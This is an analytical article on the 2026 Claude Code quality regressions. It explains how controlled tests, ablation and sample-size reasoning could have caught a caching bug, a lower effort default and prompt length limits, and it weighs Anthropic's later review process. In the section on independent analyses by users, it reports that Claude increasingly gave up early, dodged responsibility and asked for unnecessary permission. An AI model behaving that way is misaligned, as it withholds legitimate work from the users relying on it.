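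A quality metric would also have caught the bug if the developer had measured it only on resumed sessions. Suppose 5% of sessions are resumed after an hour, and the bug raises the failure rate among those from 20% to 30%. The failure rate across all sessions then rises by only half a point, and a test needs about 101,000 sessions per arm, each from a different user, to detect it. A test on resumed sessions alone needs 290 per arm, which would come from about 5,800 total sessions per arm. This comparison is fair even though the subgroup forms during the test, because the change has no effect until a session has been idle for an hour. The developer should count only each user's first such session, since a bad experience could affect whether they leave and resume another.

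For the lower effort setting, a control arm would have helped only with a guardrail on quality, because the change did reduce delay as intended. Anthropic's evaluations had shown the small loss of intelligence, so the mistake was misjudging how much users would mind. Setting a non-inferiority margin would have required the team to decide beforehand how much quality it would give up for speed. Suitable measures of quality include how much of the code users keep and how often they tell the assistant to redo its work.

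The number of users who switched back to high effort would have been a misleading metric. Most kept the medium default even after Anthropic added notices, but many people never change a default, whether or not it suits them. In a randomized test, the developer could assign users to a medium or high default and compare how many switch away from each. If 10% of the medium group raised their effort setting and only 3% of the high group lowered theirs, that would suggest a preference for high effort, even though most people changed nothing.

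The length limits would have been the hardest regression to catch by testing on live users. In GitHub's final Copilot experiment, the 95% interval for code retained after five minutes extended 6 points either side of the estimate. With that much noise, a test would detect a true fall of 3% only about one time in six. Users might also like shorter answers even when the code is slightly worse, so thumbs ratings could rise despite the regression. For this change, a larger offline evaluation was a better first check.

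### Ablation after the incident

Anthropic found the effect of the length limits through ablation, removing lines from the prompt to see how each one affected the results. It used a broader set of evaluations than it had before the release, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits in its April 20 release.

Removing a line from the full prompt can reveal problems that testing the line by itself would miss. Anthropic says the length limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". If two instructions are harmless separately but lower the score by 3 points together, adding either one to a clean prompt has no effect, while removing either one from the full prompt restores all 3 points. The developer then knows the lines interact but still has to decide which to drop.

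An ordinary evaluation can also miss a 3% drop. If a model passes 70% of tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one, a developer needs about 3,800 tasks per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the developer runs both prompts on the same tasks and the results differ on a tenth of them, about 860 tasks are enough. A release check with 200 tasks would usually show no significant regression.

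The 3% drop is less certain than it may sound, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, the number of evaluations it ran or a confidence interval. It also doesn't say whether 3% means percentage points or a relative fall. With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance. Chance is less likely here because two models showed the same drop, but both took the same evaluation, so its quirks may have affected both results. Reverting was still sensible, because the instruction was easy to remove and its only purpose was to make responses shorter.

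### Independent analyses by users

Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, produced the most detailed outside analysis. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), she examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 reasoning blocks. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing first. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that cases where Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

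She also linked the decline to a February change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that this change affected only the display. He argued that because saved transcripts no longer included the reasoning, someone analyzing them could wrongly conclude that Claude was reasoning less. But he confirmed that two other February changes would have affected how deeply Claude reasoned, and said the team had evaluated both carefully.

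Some of the decline Laurenzo measured therefore began before any of the three changes Anthropic later blamed. Her sample includes many tool uses but covers only one organization's work, and her analysis is a before-and-after comparison, so a harder project in March could have produced some of the same pattern. Her data are more useful for showing developers what to measure. The number of files Claude reads before its first edit is available for every session, doesn't depend on user complaints, and would be easy to compare between the arms of an A/B test.

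InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a script to counteract them and reported that Claude's work improved, which InfoQ treats as validation of Anthropic's diagnosis. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's impression and the script targeted five different faults.

### What Anthropic promised and what has happened since

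In April 2026, Anthropic promised to evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt separately on each model and to continue its ablations. For any change that might reduce intelligence, it promised broader evaluations, a gradual rollout and a soak period, which holds the change at one stage to give problems time to appear. It also said more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code.

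These measures address some of the failures better than others. Per-model evaluations could catch another harmful prompt if they include enough tasks. A soak period gives people time to leave a session and resume it, which a short check does not. But a gradual rollout without a control arm only limits how many users a bad change reaches, and the team would still have to distinguish a small rise in complaints from normal variation.

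*How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), an October post from Anthropic, describes the company's newer process, which aims to use as little human review time as possible without raising the rate of incidents or reverted changes. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the post, new behavior usually goes to employees first, behind a switch that the team can turn off immediately. Public releases then go to a "latest" channel before a "stable" one. Changes to caching or the system prompt need one person's approval. That requirement alone offers limited protection, since the March caching bug had passed several human reviews.

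The main evidence that the process works is a fall in reverts. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for June to September, when the number of code changes the Claude Code team merged more than doubled and the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. If those figures were exactly double and 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes, so users could have met more faults even though the revert rate fell. The rate can also fall because the extra changes are small and safe, or because engineers have had less time to find faults in the September changes.

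The revert rate also reflects only problems that somebody has noticed and traced, so the caching bug added nothing to it while making Claude forgetful. A fall in the rate suggests that Anthropic's code is breaking less often, but doesn't show whether the new evaluations and soak periods would catch a small decline in the quality of Claude's answers.

Anthropic promised to improve its code review tool and has since released it to customers. When the company tested the tool on the changes that had introduced the caching bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is a single case, and Anthropic already knew there was a bug to find. The developer paddo (2026) objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that every automated reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. In 51 cases from paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed a change that Claude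 had passed and found a serious bug in 29. The sample is small and comes from one person's projects, and another pass by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. Still, the result is a reason not to treat one model's approval as proof that a change is safe.
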